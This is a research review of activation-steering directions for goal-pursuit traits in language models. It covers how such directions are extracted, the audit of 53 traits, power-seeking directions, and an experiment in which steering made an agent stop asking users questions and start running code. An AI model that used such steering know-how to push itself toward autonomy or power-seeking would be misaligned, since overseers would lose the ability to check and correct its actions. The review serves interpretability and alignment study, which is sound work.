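# Activation directions for goal-pursuit traits in language models, and what they show about stable dispositions

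## Traits, dispositions and directions in activation space

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, which can be treated as a point in a space. Work since about 2023 has found that the activations for different kinds of text differ in consistent ways. Flattering answers, for instance, lie further along one direction in the space than frank answers do. Researchers can measure how far a model's activations lie along such a direction, and they can push them further along it while the model runs and observe how the output changes. Much of this work has dealt with sycophancy, malice and the invention of facts. Less has dealt with goal-pursuit traits, such as ambition, persistence and rule-bending, which are tendencies that govern how hard, or by what means, a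 model pursues a task.

If a model pursues its goal to the maximum in one test and stops at "good enough" in another, it may have a stable trait that shows itself differently in the two settings, or it may only be responding to the wording. Herbert Simon called stopping at "good enough" satisficing, which means aiming for an acceptable result, or aspiration level, instead of the best possible one. A satisficer behaves differently once it has reached its target. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) describes an organism whose attitude to risk switches according to whether it has met its goal. One fixed rule can therefore produce both eager and idle behaviour, so a difference between two tests doesn't by itself show that anything in the model has changed.

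### What behaviour leaves open

Models behave in both ways. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) gave two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, a 100-step control task in which they chose how much to consume to keep a quantity near a target despite random drift. With one quantity to regulate, both models largely succeeded. With two independent quantities, both showed a pattern of driving one of them far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its dose from 15 to 325 in increments of five, with a few interruptions, and finished 10,978 units above a target of 100. The evidence is thin, with ten runs per model and failure patterns identified partly by reading logs by hand. The logs fit four explanations. The models might be continuing the pattern of their own recent moves, falling back on maximization when unsure, or failing to keep two objectives apart, or their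 activations might drift over a long repetitive episode.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, looked at the opposite failing, too little effort. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities towards a given goal, and they score it as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{E[R_{\pi}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi_c} E[R_{\pi_c}] - E[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

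where $R_{\pi}$ is the model's return on the task, $R_{\pi_0}$ the return from random actions, and $R_{\pi_c}$ the return from a policy with the same capabilities as the model. The maximum stands for full use of those capabilities, and the experimenters estimate it from how well the model does each subtask alone. If random stacking gives a tower of 14 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm and the model builds 16 cm, the score is 0.5.

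In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a model takes noisy measurements of blocks and then builds the tallest tower it can from two of them. Every model they compared (from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, in spring 2025) took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first stage of a building job than when it was the whole job. Effort therefore seems to depend on the setting, but the ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across four tasks, and Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign of an intrinsic and somewhat task-independent property. They also allow that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. If so, a low score could reflect strong pursuit of a competing goal.

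Instructions also affect how much effort a model makes. A system prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on the measuring task, though not to the level its abilities allowed, and a prompt telling it that its answer didn't matter worsened its performance. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) reports a larger effect on Claude Sonnet 4. A system prompt expressing trust in the model increased its investigative steps from 27.6 to 48.0 per run of nine debugging scenarios, while threats of replacement made no significant difference. WUJI describes this as a shift from satisficing to maximizing. The evidence is weak, partly because a single author both wrote and tested the prompt. The prompt also contains a five-step debugging method, so the extra steps may just be the model following instructions. In addition, the table for the first of the paper's two experiments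 lists 51 hidden issues within a total of 33, which can't be right as captioned.

Questionnaires might seem a more direct way to measure a trait, but their scores can be systematic without reflecting one. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality inventory with items worded in both directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". They model an answer as

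$$x = m + k(\theta - m) + b + \varepsilon$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta$ the trait, $b$ a bias towards one end of the scale and $\varepsilon$ noise. The sign $k$ is +1 for an item worded towards the trait and −1 for an item worded against it. A trait therefore pushes answers to the two kinds of item apart, while a bias pushes them the same way. Across respondents, the covariance between the two averages is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$, so its sign shows which source of variation is larger. Among 20,993 people the correlation was strongly negative on all five personality dimensions. Among the models it was positive on all five, from 0.61 to 0.81, and bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between them, against 9–16% in people.

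That result concerns differences between models, so it doesn't rule out a trait that all 56 share to the same degree. However, the trait estimates cluster near the midpoint, where a model with no trait would also score. Meyer and colleagues do supply a usable criterion, which is that a trait produces the same profile across items, framings and tasks.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, describe two further weaknesses of behavioural tests that support examining a model's activations. A model may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability rather than the drive, and a model with bad goals may behave well whenever good behaviour serves them. In their experiment, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, moves through a grid towards a goal square. When the grid contained a useless key, the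 model picked it up in 17% of runs. The moves alone don't show whether this was a tendency to collect things or a habit from puzzles in which keys open doors. Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small models that predict a label from activations, and recovered the agent's approximate position, the location of the goal and several of its planned moves. These are beliefs and plans rather than traits, but they show that activations can carry information about goal pursuit beyond what the moves reveal.

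### From activations to a trait direction

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer reads from a running activation called the residual stream and adds its output to it. Researchers usually look for traits in the residual stream. The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) summarizes as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in the space of residual-stream activations. A trait direction, also called a persona vector or trait vector, is a vector in that space that researchers associate with a trait. But a model need not represent everything it uses as a direction. The map of the grid that Arghal and colleagues recovered, for example, was in non-linear form.

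*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) treats a persona as a "behavioral disposition" and specifies it with a written description and a scoring rubric. "Disposition" here means whatever the rubric scores, and whether the model has a standing tendency of that kind is a separate question.

To find the direction, researchers write contrastive prompts, paired instructions of which one elicits the trait and the other suppresses it, and have the model answer the same questions under both. A judge model, a language model that scores how strongly a response shows the trait, helps to discard answers that miss their instruction. The rest is subtraction. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write it as

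$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h(x)$$

where $D^+$ is the set of responses that show the trait, $D^-$ the set that don't, and $h(x)$ the average activation at one layer over the tokens of response $x$.

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two responses that show the trait have activations (3,1) and (5,3), and two responses without it have activations (1,2) and (1,0). The averages are (4,2) and (1,1), and the trait direction is their difference, (3,1).

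A new response has the activation (2,2). Its projection, the distance it lies along the direction, is the dot product with the direction divided by the direction's length:

$$\frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} = \frac{2 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 1}{\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}} = \frac{8}{3.16} \approx 2.53$$

This number is the model's trait level in that context. The scale has no natural zero, so 2.53 means little without a comparison. The trait-free average projects to 1.26 and the trait-showing average to 4.43, so the new response lies 40% of the way from the first to the second. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) uses this same fraction to measure traits, converting a neutral prompt's position between the two averages into a score. If the judge gives trait-free answers 10 out of 100 and trait-showing answers 90, a fraction of 0.4 gives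 a score of 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 42.

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and the multiple is called the steering coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.5, the activation (2,2) becomes (2,2) + 0.5 × (3,1) = (3.5, 2.5), and its projection onto the direction rises from 2.53 to 4.11. This rise follows from the arithmetic and would occur for any vector, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the model then writes or acts differently. Coefficients from different papers aren't directly comparable. Zeng and colleagues multiply the raw direction by up to 2.5, whereas Moskvoretskii and colleagues first scale it to the typical size of activations at that layer, so their coefficient is a fraction of that size.

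The vector $v$ captures whatever differs on average between the two sets of responses. This may include length, tone or the effect of having received an odd instruction, so the formula doesn't guarantee that $v$ is the trait. Even when such a direction works, there are competing accounts of what it is.

### Direction stability and level stability

"The trait is stable" can mean two things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the other.

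A direction is stable if it encodes or controls the same trait in different contexts. One check is to extract a direction for the trait from each of two contexts and compare them. If coding tasks give (3,1) and negotiation tasks give (1,3), the cosine of the angle between them is 6/10 = 0.6, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones. The more practical check is to steer with the coding direction in a negotiation and see whether it has the same effect there.

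Level stability means that a model's projection onto the trait direction stays similar across contexts without steering. Suppose A and B are versions of one model that received different further training, and the same persistence direction works in both.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

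Models A and B have the same direction and the same mean level, but only A's level is stable. If persistent behaviour began at a level of 2.5, A would never show it and B would show it on every other prompt. The two models would seem equally persistent to anyone who knew only the mean.

Published averages can also hide variation between prompts. Zeng and colleagues call a trait "natural" when a judge scores its expression without steering at an average of at least 70 out of 100 and full-strength steering adds no more than 10 points. By that standard, all nine of their agentic traits, including "autonomous" and "goal-oriented", are natural in both models they tested, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. This is good evidence that these models express such traits by default. But a model could average 70 by scoring 100 on half of the prompts and 40 on the other half.

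Repeating one prompt doesn't establish that a trait's level is stable either. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found that personality scores barely varied over five trials under neutral conditions but shifted when the prompt placed the model in a particular location or described an event. Model B could be just as regular, returning 0.5, 3.5, 1.0 and 3.0 each time. It might well be following a constant rule without having a constant level, for example by persisting only while a target is unmet, as a satisficer does. Levels can also shift together across models without changing the models' ranking, which is roughly the pattern Everitt and colleagues found in effort. Anyone claiming stability therefore has to specify whether the level, the rule or the ranking stays the same.

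The two questions also have to be answered in order. If the direction stops tracking persistence in a new context, projections onto it there no longer measure persistence, so a steady value would be no evidence about the trait.

### Six tests for a disposition

A direction is evidence that a model has a disposition to the extent that it passes the following tests, which later sections discuss in order.

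1. Researchers can extract it. The model has to produce both responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and a refusal to write either kind leaves nothing to subtract.

2. The projection predicts behaviour on new tasks. Answers to questions are a modest start: one of the agentic items in Zeng and colleagues' set asks the model how it would proceed after a teammate agent has stopped over ambiguous instructions, with a deadline close. What a model writes in reply may differ from what it does with tools and a real deadline.

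3. Steering changes behaviour, and by more than a random vector would; Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran random and shuffled controls for this reason. A null result needs care when the trait is already near its ceiling. Full-strength steering raised the agentic traits by only 3.78 points on average in Qwen3-8B and 2.42 in gpt-oss-20b, but Zeng and colleagues pushed only upwards, so a goal-orientation direction might still work as a brake.

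4. The change is specific to the trait. If steering for persistence also makes answers longer, ruder or less coherent, a longer transcript may be a side effect and no sign of persistence.

5. The direction holds in other contexts: different prompts, tasks and personas (characters that a model plays on instruction or through training), and after further training. This is direction stability.

6. The unsteered level is consistent across contexts, or varies by a rule that researchers can state in advance. The direction in the example could pass the other five tests in model B and fail this one.

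## Which traits yield a direction when they are extracted

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the automated procedure that much of the work on trait directions has used since, and demonstrated it on traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. Researchers supply a trait and a short description of it, and language models carry out most of the remaining steps. The procedure subtracts the model's average activations without the trait from those with it. This always returns a vector, so most of the difficulty lies in finding out what the vector represents.

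### From a description to a vector

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the procedure to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for both ends of each of the Big Five personality dimensions. They gave a description of each trait to a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote five pairs of contrastive system prompts, 40 questions likely to bring the trait out, and a rubric for scoring the trait from 0 to 100. They used half of the questions for extraction and the other half for testing. The directions scored slightly lower on a personality benchmark when a far smaller model wrote the prompts (8.93, against 9.60 with Claude's prompts).

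Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) give examples of their empathy prompts in *Neural Transparency*. The positive prompt asks for deep understanding and compassion, and the negative prompt asks for detachment and attention to the facts alone. One question is about a close friend who has just lost a job. They collected 400 answers from Llama-3.2-3B by asking 40 questions with each of ten prompts.

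A judge model then scores every answer. Karny and colleagues kept an answer to a positive prompt if it scored above 50 and an answer to a negative prompt if it scored below 50. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, also required a coherence score of at least 50. The prompt, not the judge, determines whether an answer is labeled positive or negative, as *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (2026) explains. Both groups therefore consist of answers the model wrote under instruction, and neither shows how the model behaves when nobody asks for the trait.

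The filter can also distort the direction. Suppose a model answers selfishly on request, except when a question is about money. After filtering, the selfish group will contain fewer answers about money than the unselfish group, so the difference between their average activations will partly encode the topic. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping or dropping the two answers to each question as a pair.

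Researchers next average the activations over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in each group. Wu and Henriksson also averaged over the prompt's tokens and took readings at its last token, but they used the answer averages in their experiments. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tested three models on four families of steering tasks and found that changing the source of the activations, while keeping the steering itself fixed, substantially changed how often steering worked. The strongest directions came from points where the model was about to produce the behaviour, and it wasn't enough for the behaviour to appear somewhere in the source text. An extraction may therefore fail because the researchers read the activations in the wrong place.

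The subtraction gives one vector per layer, so the last step is to choose a layer. Feng and colleagues steered with each vector at five layers, using a coefficient of 1, and had a judge score the answers. Without steering, the answers scored 2.8 for "careless".

| Layer | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "careless" | 3.6 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 84.4 | 17.5 |
| Average over all ten traits | 50.5 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 71.4 | 56.7 |

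Testing only layer 15 or layer 25 would have suggested that steering barely affects carelessness. Wu and Henriksson use one layer near the middle of each model for all traits, which risks missing an effect at another layer. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reduces this risk by steering at all 32 layers of Qwen3.5-9B, though this takes more compute. Averaging over layers can also hide a strong effect at one of them. The mean gain for "careless" over the five layers is 23.2 points, while the gain at layer 20 alone is 81.6.

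### The audit of 53 traits

The audit by Zeng and colleagues is the broadest application of this pipeline to goal-pursuit traits. They steered Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b along each direction at several layers. They then gave each trait one of three labels, including "natural", based on its baseline (the judge's average score without steering) and its gain (the average rise under full-strength steering).

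| Label | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less |
| Steerable | below 70 | 10 or more, with an upward trend in at least one layer |
| Intractable | below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable examples to extract from |

These definitions leave out traits with a high baseline and a large gain. One trait, "optimistic" in gpt-oss-20b, had both, with a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, and Zeng and colleagues count it as steerable. The results by domain are below, with Qwen3-8B first and gpt-oss-20b second in each pair of numbers.

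| Domain | Traits | Natural | Steerable | Intractable | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6, 6 | 10, 10 | 1, 1 | 18.39, 11.56 |
| Generic style and personality | 19 | 3, 7 | 16, 7 | 0, 4 | 21.36, 11.30 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 6, 7 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 8.09, 3.66 |
| Agentic | 9 | 9, 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3.78, 2.42 |

The generic counts for gpt-oss-20b add up to 18 because the model refused to write examples of "evil". Zeng and colleagues used a related model to help recover a direction for that trait.

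The nine agentic traits are resourceful, opportunistic, context-aware, adaptable, collaborative, autonomous, goal-oriented, curious and ethical. Ambition and persistence aren't on the list. The closest trait to persistence is "resourceful", whose low end is giving up quickly. Rule-bending appears only in the low end of "ethical", which includes a willingness to bend rules and exploit loopholes, and in a remark that an opportunistic agent risks cutting corners.

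Zeng and colleagues conclude that agentic behaviour is part of how these models work by default, "not a dormant direction waiting to be activated". Their clinician results make the general idea plausible. A psychologist who hadn't seen the steering results marked seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable, and six of those seven were natural in both models. None of the ten traits marked as undesirable was natural. Training that rewards good bedside manner could plausibly also reward getting tasks done.

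However, the label "natural" is very weak evidence about whether a trait has a direction. The label requires a high baseline and a small gain from steering, and the gain would also be small if the vector had no effect or reduced the trait. In gpt-oss-20b, full-strength steering along the "humorous" direction lowered the humour score by 27.40 points, yet Zeng and colleagues list humour among that model's most natural traits. They could also predict most labels from the baseline and whether the model refused to write examples, with almost no use of the vectors. This shortcut agreed with the full procedure on 49 of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss-20b. The finding that all nine agentic traits are natural is therefore mainly evidence about trait levels, as a judge scores them in text, and does not show whether any of the nine vectors controls anything.

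The labels are fairly robust to the choice of cutoffs. When Zeng and colleagues tried gain cutoffs of 5 and 15 instead of 10, at most ten traits per model changed label, and almost all the agentic traits were still labeled natural. The gains are less precise. They are averages over layers, so a vector that worked well at one layer could still show a small gain, as "careless" would have if its effect had been milder. They also have no error bars for individual traits.

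### A ceiling or a default

Scores can't exceed 100, so a trait with a baseline of 92 can gain at most 8 and counts as natural whatever effect the vector has. Zeng and colleagues plot the baselines on an axis rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so it is unclear how often this happened among the agentic traits.

Feng and colleagues show what a ceiling can hide, because they also pushed traits downwards. These are some of their scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by steering coefficient:

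| Trait | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Their description of "dependable" includes being disciplined and goal-oriented, which makes it the closest of their ten traits to goal pursuit. Steering upward along its direction appears to have no useful effect, but steering downward lowers the model's score by 24.6 points. The agentic directions in the audit could also be effective only when steering downward.

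A fall from a high score is weak evidence by itself, since anything that damages the answers tends to make them less dependable. Wu and Henriksson steered models along seven traits and their opposites while the models wrote short answers to school exam questions. In Qwen3-4B, steering towards the opposite lowered answer quality for all seven traits, even where the opposite was "factual" or "serious". To tell whether steering against a trait specifically reduces it or only damages the answers, researchers would have to compare the results with those from random vectors of the same length. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no random-vector controls and no systematic sweep of negative coefficients.

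A high baseline can also come from the questions. One item for "goal-oriented" is about how to re-centre a research project that is drifting into side topics while the user keeps repeating that the goal is a memo for tomorrow's meeting. An item for "opportunistic" is about how to pivot when a search has stalled and a newly uploaded slide deck answers many of the open questions. Almost any competent reply will score well, because the question already contains the goal or the opportunity. Traits that pull against each other, such as "autonomous" and "collaborative" or "opportunistic" and "ethical", both scored high, which fits this reading. The judge may mostly have been rewarding sensible handling of the situation. A better question would give the model a reason not to pursue the goal, for instance by making the memo impossible to finish on time without exceeding the agent's access rights.

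The choice of judge raises a smaller doubt. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b to score all the answers, including its own. They compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on answers from a third model and found similar patterns, but this comparison covered only evil, hallucination and sycophancy, and no agentic traits.

The audit contains some information about how steady trait levels are from one answer to the next. Zeng and colleagues kept the score of every answer for 22 of the 53 traits, drawn from all four domains. Without steering, the standard deviation averaged 12.23 points. A model that alternated between 100 and 40 would have a standard deviation of 30, so swings of that size weren't typical. Some did occur, since the largest standard deviation for any combination of trait, layer and steering strength was 44.22. These figures mix differences between questions with random variation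 between answers to the same question, and all the questions for a trait come from one narrow family.

### Written answers and actual choices

Every score in the audit comes from a single written answer, with no tools and no later turns. Sun and Zhang tested whether a direction extracted from such answers also governs choices, for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen2.5-7B. They extracted an altruism direction from answers to 50 moral dilemmas and then steered the model while it played economic games.

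The direction carried over to choices fairly well in the simplest case, the dictator game, where a player divides $100 with a stranger who has no say. The model gave away $15 on average without steering and $55 with a coefficient of 3. In a game about compensating someone for an earlier loss, steering changed what the model said more than what it offered. Between coefficients of 0 and 5, the judge's altruism ratings tripled, while the sum offered rose by half.

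The mismatch between the judge's ratings and the model's choices was worse for forgiveness. Steering along that direction raised the judge's forgiveness ratings in all the games, but the model's choices became less forgiving as the coefficient rose in a trust game after a betrayal, a game about costly punishment and a game about choosing a partner. The judge may have mistaken talk of rebuilding trust for forgiveness. In the trust game transcripts, the steered model wrote at length about rebuilding confidence and then sent a cautious sum of around $30, whereas the unsteered model tended to sympathize with the other player and to dwell on what it might gain by investing.

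Baselines can mislead in the same way. Feng and colleagues' judge gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 90.8 out of 100 for compassion and 7.7 for self-interest. In Sun and Zhang's dictator game, a model of the same name and size kept $85 of its $100. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, and keeping most of the money in an anonymous game may be weak evidence about character. But if a model can score 90.8 for compassion and still keep that much, a model with a high score for "goal-oriented" could fall well short of full effort on a real task.

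Sun and Zhang also found that steering away from altruism had weak and variable effects. In two of the games, coefficients below −2 increased the amount the model offered. They suggest that selfishness may have its own direction rather than being the opposite end of the altruism direction. Similarly, steering a model away from "persistent" might make it vague or incoherent without making it more willing to stop.

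### Power-seeking, ambition and maximizing

Among traits closer to ambition, the evidence is clearest for power-seeking. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) extracted directions for 50 behaviours from Llama 3.1 8B, using five positive prompts, five negative prompts and 20 questions per behaviour. Power-seeking was one of the three behaviours where steering outperformed a plain instruction to play the part by the most.

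The score again comes from a judge reading text, and strong steering badly degraded that text. Averaged over all 50 behaviours, coherence was 49.3 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance to the question fell to 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. Bas and Novak observe that steered models often ignore the user's question and talk about the steered behaviour instead. An answer that does this by talking about gaining control would presumably score high for power-seeking, but it is weak evidence that the model would try to gain control of anything.

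They go further and suggest that misaligned behaviours such as power-seeking are "primitive" drives in the model. The data don't support this, because the same method steered the same model effectively towards double spacing, which isn't a drive.

The contrasting instructions used to extract a power-seeking direction also affect what it represents. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) instructs the model to answer as someone who seeks to maximize power and influence for the positive examples, and as someone who values humility, collaboration and limited authority for the negative ones. The two sets of answers will differ in arrogance and willingness to work with others, as well as in any appetite for power. A confident answer could therefore project high on the direction without expressing a wish for power.

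A search of arXiv in October 2026 found no extracted direction for ambition under that name, and another search found none separating maximizing from satisficing. Both searches were narrow. They did not cover research on human values, where a direction for "achievement" might be much the same as one for ambition, and they could have missed an entry in a long list of traits. The closest trait to ambition in Feng and colleagues' set is "self-interested", which they describe as competitive and focused on personal goals. Its score rose only from 7.7 to 20.8 under their strongest steering, as the table above shows. They attribute this small rise to safety training, but a poorly extracted vector would give the same result.

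The closest match to a maximizing direction is one that controls how long a model reasons. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes earlier work that found such directions by comparing activations for answers with different amounts of reasoning. The paper itself claims that models set the amount after reading the question and before writing any of the answer. Reasoning length is related to effort, but a satisficer also reasons for a long time when a question is difficult, so length doesn't show where the model's standard for "good enough" lies. And if the question determines the amount, the level along this direction should change from question to question.

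In any case, the standard pipeline may be badly suited to finding a maximizing direction. Maximizers and satisficers behave differently only after they reach an acceptable result. Answers to single questions rarely include that point, and when they do, averaging activations over all of an answer's tokens would dilute the difference. An extraction would need tasks with a stated target, and activations from the steps just after the model meets it. It would also have to control for length, since the maximizing transcripts would be longer.

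Even the agentic directions that researchers extract may not be separate from one another. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five agentic directions built using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features. It reports that all five mainly shifted one shared disposition towards agency.

### What a successful extraction establishes

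Researchers can extract hundreds of directions from one model, which limits what any one of them can prove. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and then express 240 traits, including "methodical" and "disorganized", "calm" and "mercurial". A model can't be disposed to all of these at once, but it can write in any of these ways when a prompt asks for it, and its activations then differ consistently. A successful extraction therefore shows that the model represents the trait as a concept and can express it. A vector for "autonomous" is not, by itself, evidence that the model is inclined to act without permission, just as a vector for "ghost" is not evidence that it is inclined to behave like a ghost.

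These representations probably don't depend on the training that turns a model into an assistant. Lu and colleagues fed the role-playing answers to the base version of Gemma, which hasn't had that training, and found that the main axes along which the roles differed were nearly identical to those in the assistant version. Moskvoretskii and colleagues trace such directions to even earlier checkpoints, during pretraining.

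Extracting a direction doesn't guarantee that it can control the trait either. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart the positive and negative examples lay and how well steering worked. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Frising and Balcells in which directions for the Big Five traits were effective for reading the traits from activations but less effective for steering them. A direction can therefore mark a difference between two kinds of text without being what the model uses to produce that difference.

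Claims about disposition require looking at where a model's activations lie when no prompt asks for a trait. Lu and colleagues compared each model's average activation in its default Assistant persona with the role and trait vectors. In Gemma, the most similar traits included "methodical", "moderate" and "conscientious", and in Llama they included "strategic" and "patient". "Zealous" was among the least similar traits in Gemma, and "procrastinator" among the least similar roles in Llama. These results suggest steady, orderly work without much fervour, which fits the high agentic baselines in Zeng and colleagues' audit. However, a single average for each model, taken from answers to conversational questions such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, can't show whether its activations stay in the same place once it has a task to finish.

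## Steering experiments on autonomy, persistence and risk-taking

A model can express a trait without being inclined to it, so researchers also steer models along trait directions during tasks and record the models' actions. For goal-pursuit traits, the most direct experiment is in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, by Jia Qing Yap, an independent researcher. Yap steered an agent for autonomy, tool-use eagerness, persistence, risk calibration and deference, and counted its actions instead of having a judge model rate its answers. Steering for autonomy had a large effect, but steering for persistence and risk didn't produce the intended behaviour. Yap concludes that all five directions mainly affect a single disposition, to act independently or to defer to the user, but the counts don't support a conclusion that strong.

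### Building and testing the five directions

The model was Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Yap generated 1,520 pairs of contrastive prompts and divided each trait into three parts. Persistence, for example, combined willingness to retry, variation of strategy and reluctance to escalate. Yap recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, so the directions come from the model reading instructions, not writing answers.

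A sparse autoencoder then re-expressed each activation as a few active features, and a linear probe learned to predict from those features whether the prompt called for more or less of the trait. Each feature has its own direction in the residual stream. The steering vector is the sum of these directions, weighted by the probe:

$$v = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top} w_{\text{probe}}$$

If the probe gives weights of 2 and −1 to features with directions (1,0) and (0,1), the steering vector is (2,−1). The autoencoder keeps only the strongest features for each token, so strengthening a feature that falls below the cutoff would change nothing. Yap therefore added the steering vector to the residual stream instead.

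The agent faced 50 scenarios with tools for running code, searching the web, reading files, writing files and asking the user a question. It had up to five turns, and Yap supplied stored tool results instead of live ones. One unsteered condition and 35 steered ones gave 1,800 runs. Yap measured each trait with a simple count:

| Trait | Behavioural proxy |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 if the run contains no question to the user, otherwise 0 |
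| Deference | 1 if the run contains a question to the user, otherwise 0 |
| Tool-use eagerness | number of tool calls other than questions |
| Persistence | number of turns |
| Risk calibration | share of tool calls that run code or write a file |

Yap reports effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. A d of 1 is a shift about as large as the usual spread between runs.

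### Dose-response curves

Without steering, the agent mostly asked for help. Questions made up 78% of its tool calls, and in 38% of runs it called no tool at all. These are the results of steering for autonomy at every token:

| Coefficient | Questions per run | Other tool calls per run | Runs with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
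| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

At a coefficient of 2, the agent almost stopped asking questions and made seven times as many other tool calls (d = 1.01, 95% CI 0.60 to 1.43). It also began to run code, which it had never done without steering. Steering therefore changed what the agent did, whereas in the audit by Zeng and colleagues it had little room to raise agentic traits because they already scored so high in written answers.

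The curve is an inverted U, since the agent stopped calling tools at a coefficient of 5. A coefficient of 1 increased both questions and other tool calls. The increase in questions wasn't statistically significant, but questions should have fallen from the start if the vector simply moved the agent from asking to acting.

Steering for tool-use eagerness produced a less regular curve. At a coefficient of 2, the share of runs with no tool call rose to 58%. At 3, it fell to 26%, and the agent averaged 4.00 calls per run, excluding questions. Most of these calls were web searches. The mean had risen thirteenfold, but the effect size was only 0.39, which implies that a few runs with many searches account for most of the increase.

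Persistence had the weakest probe, with an R² of 0.561, meaning that it accounted for about 56% of the variation in the labels on held-out prompts. The best steering setting reduced questions by d = 0.45, but its p-value of 0.056 was far above Yap's threshold of 0.0014, which allowed for 35 comparisons. Stronger steering suppressed questions without adding other actions.

This null result is weak evidence about whether the model has a persistence direction. An agent with at most five turns and stored tool results has few chances to persist. The proxy also counts turns spent asking questions, so an agent that stops asking may look less persistent because it finishes sooner. Steering for persistence at a coefficient of 2 did reduce the number of turns (d = 0.52). A better test would give the agent a task that fails repeatedly, with a drawback to continuing, and count distinct attempts.

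### The claim of one agency axis

Yap next measured the effect of every vector on every proxy, using a coefficient of 2. The columns below are steering vectors and the rows are proxies.

| Proxy | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Persistence vector | Risk vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Tool use | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
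| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| Risk calibration | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Deference | −0.94 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.52 |

All five vectors increased the autonomy proxy, and none had its largest effect on its own proxy. Yet the vectors are nearly orthogonal, with no cosine above 0.086. Yap therefore argues that the "agency axis" lies in behaviour and not in activation space, and that several distinct steering directions lead to the same result.

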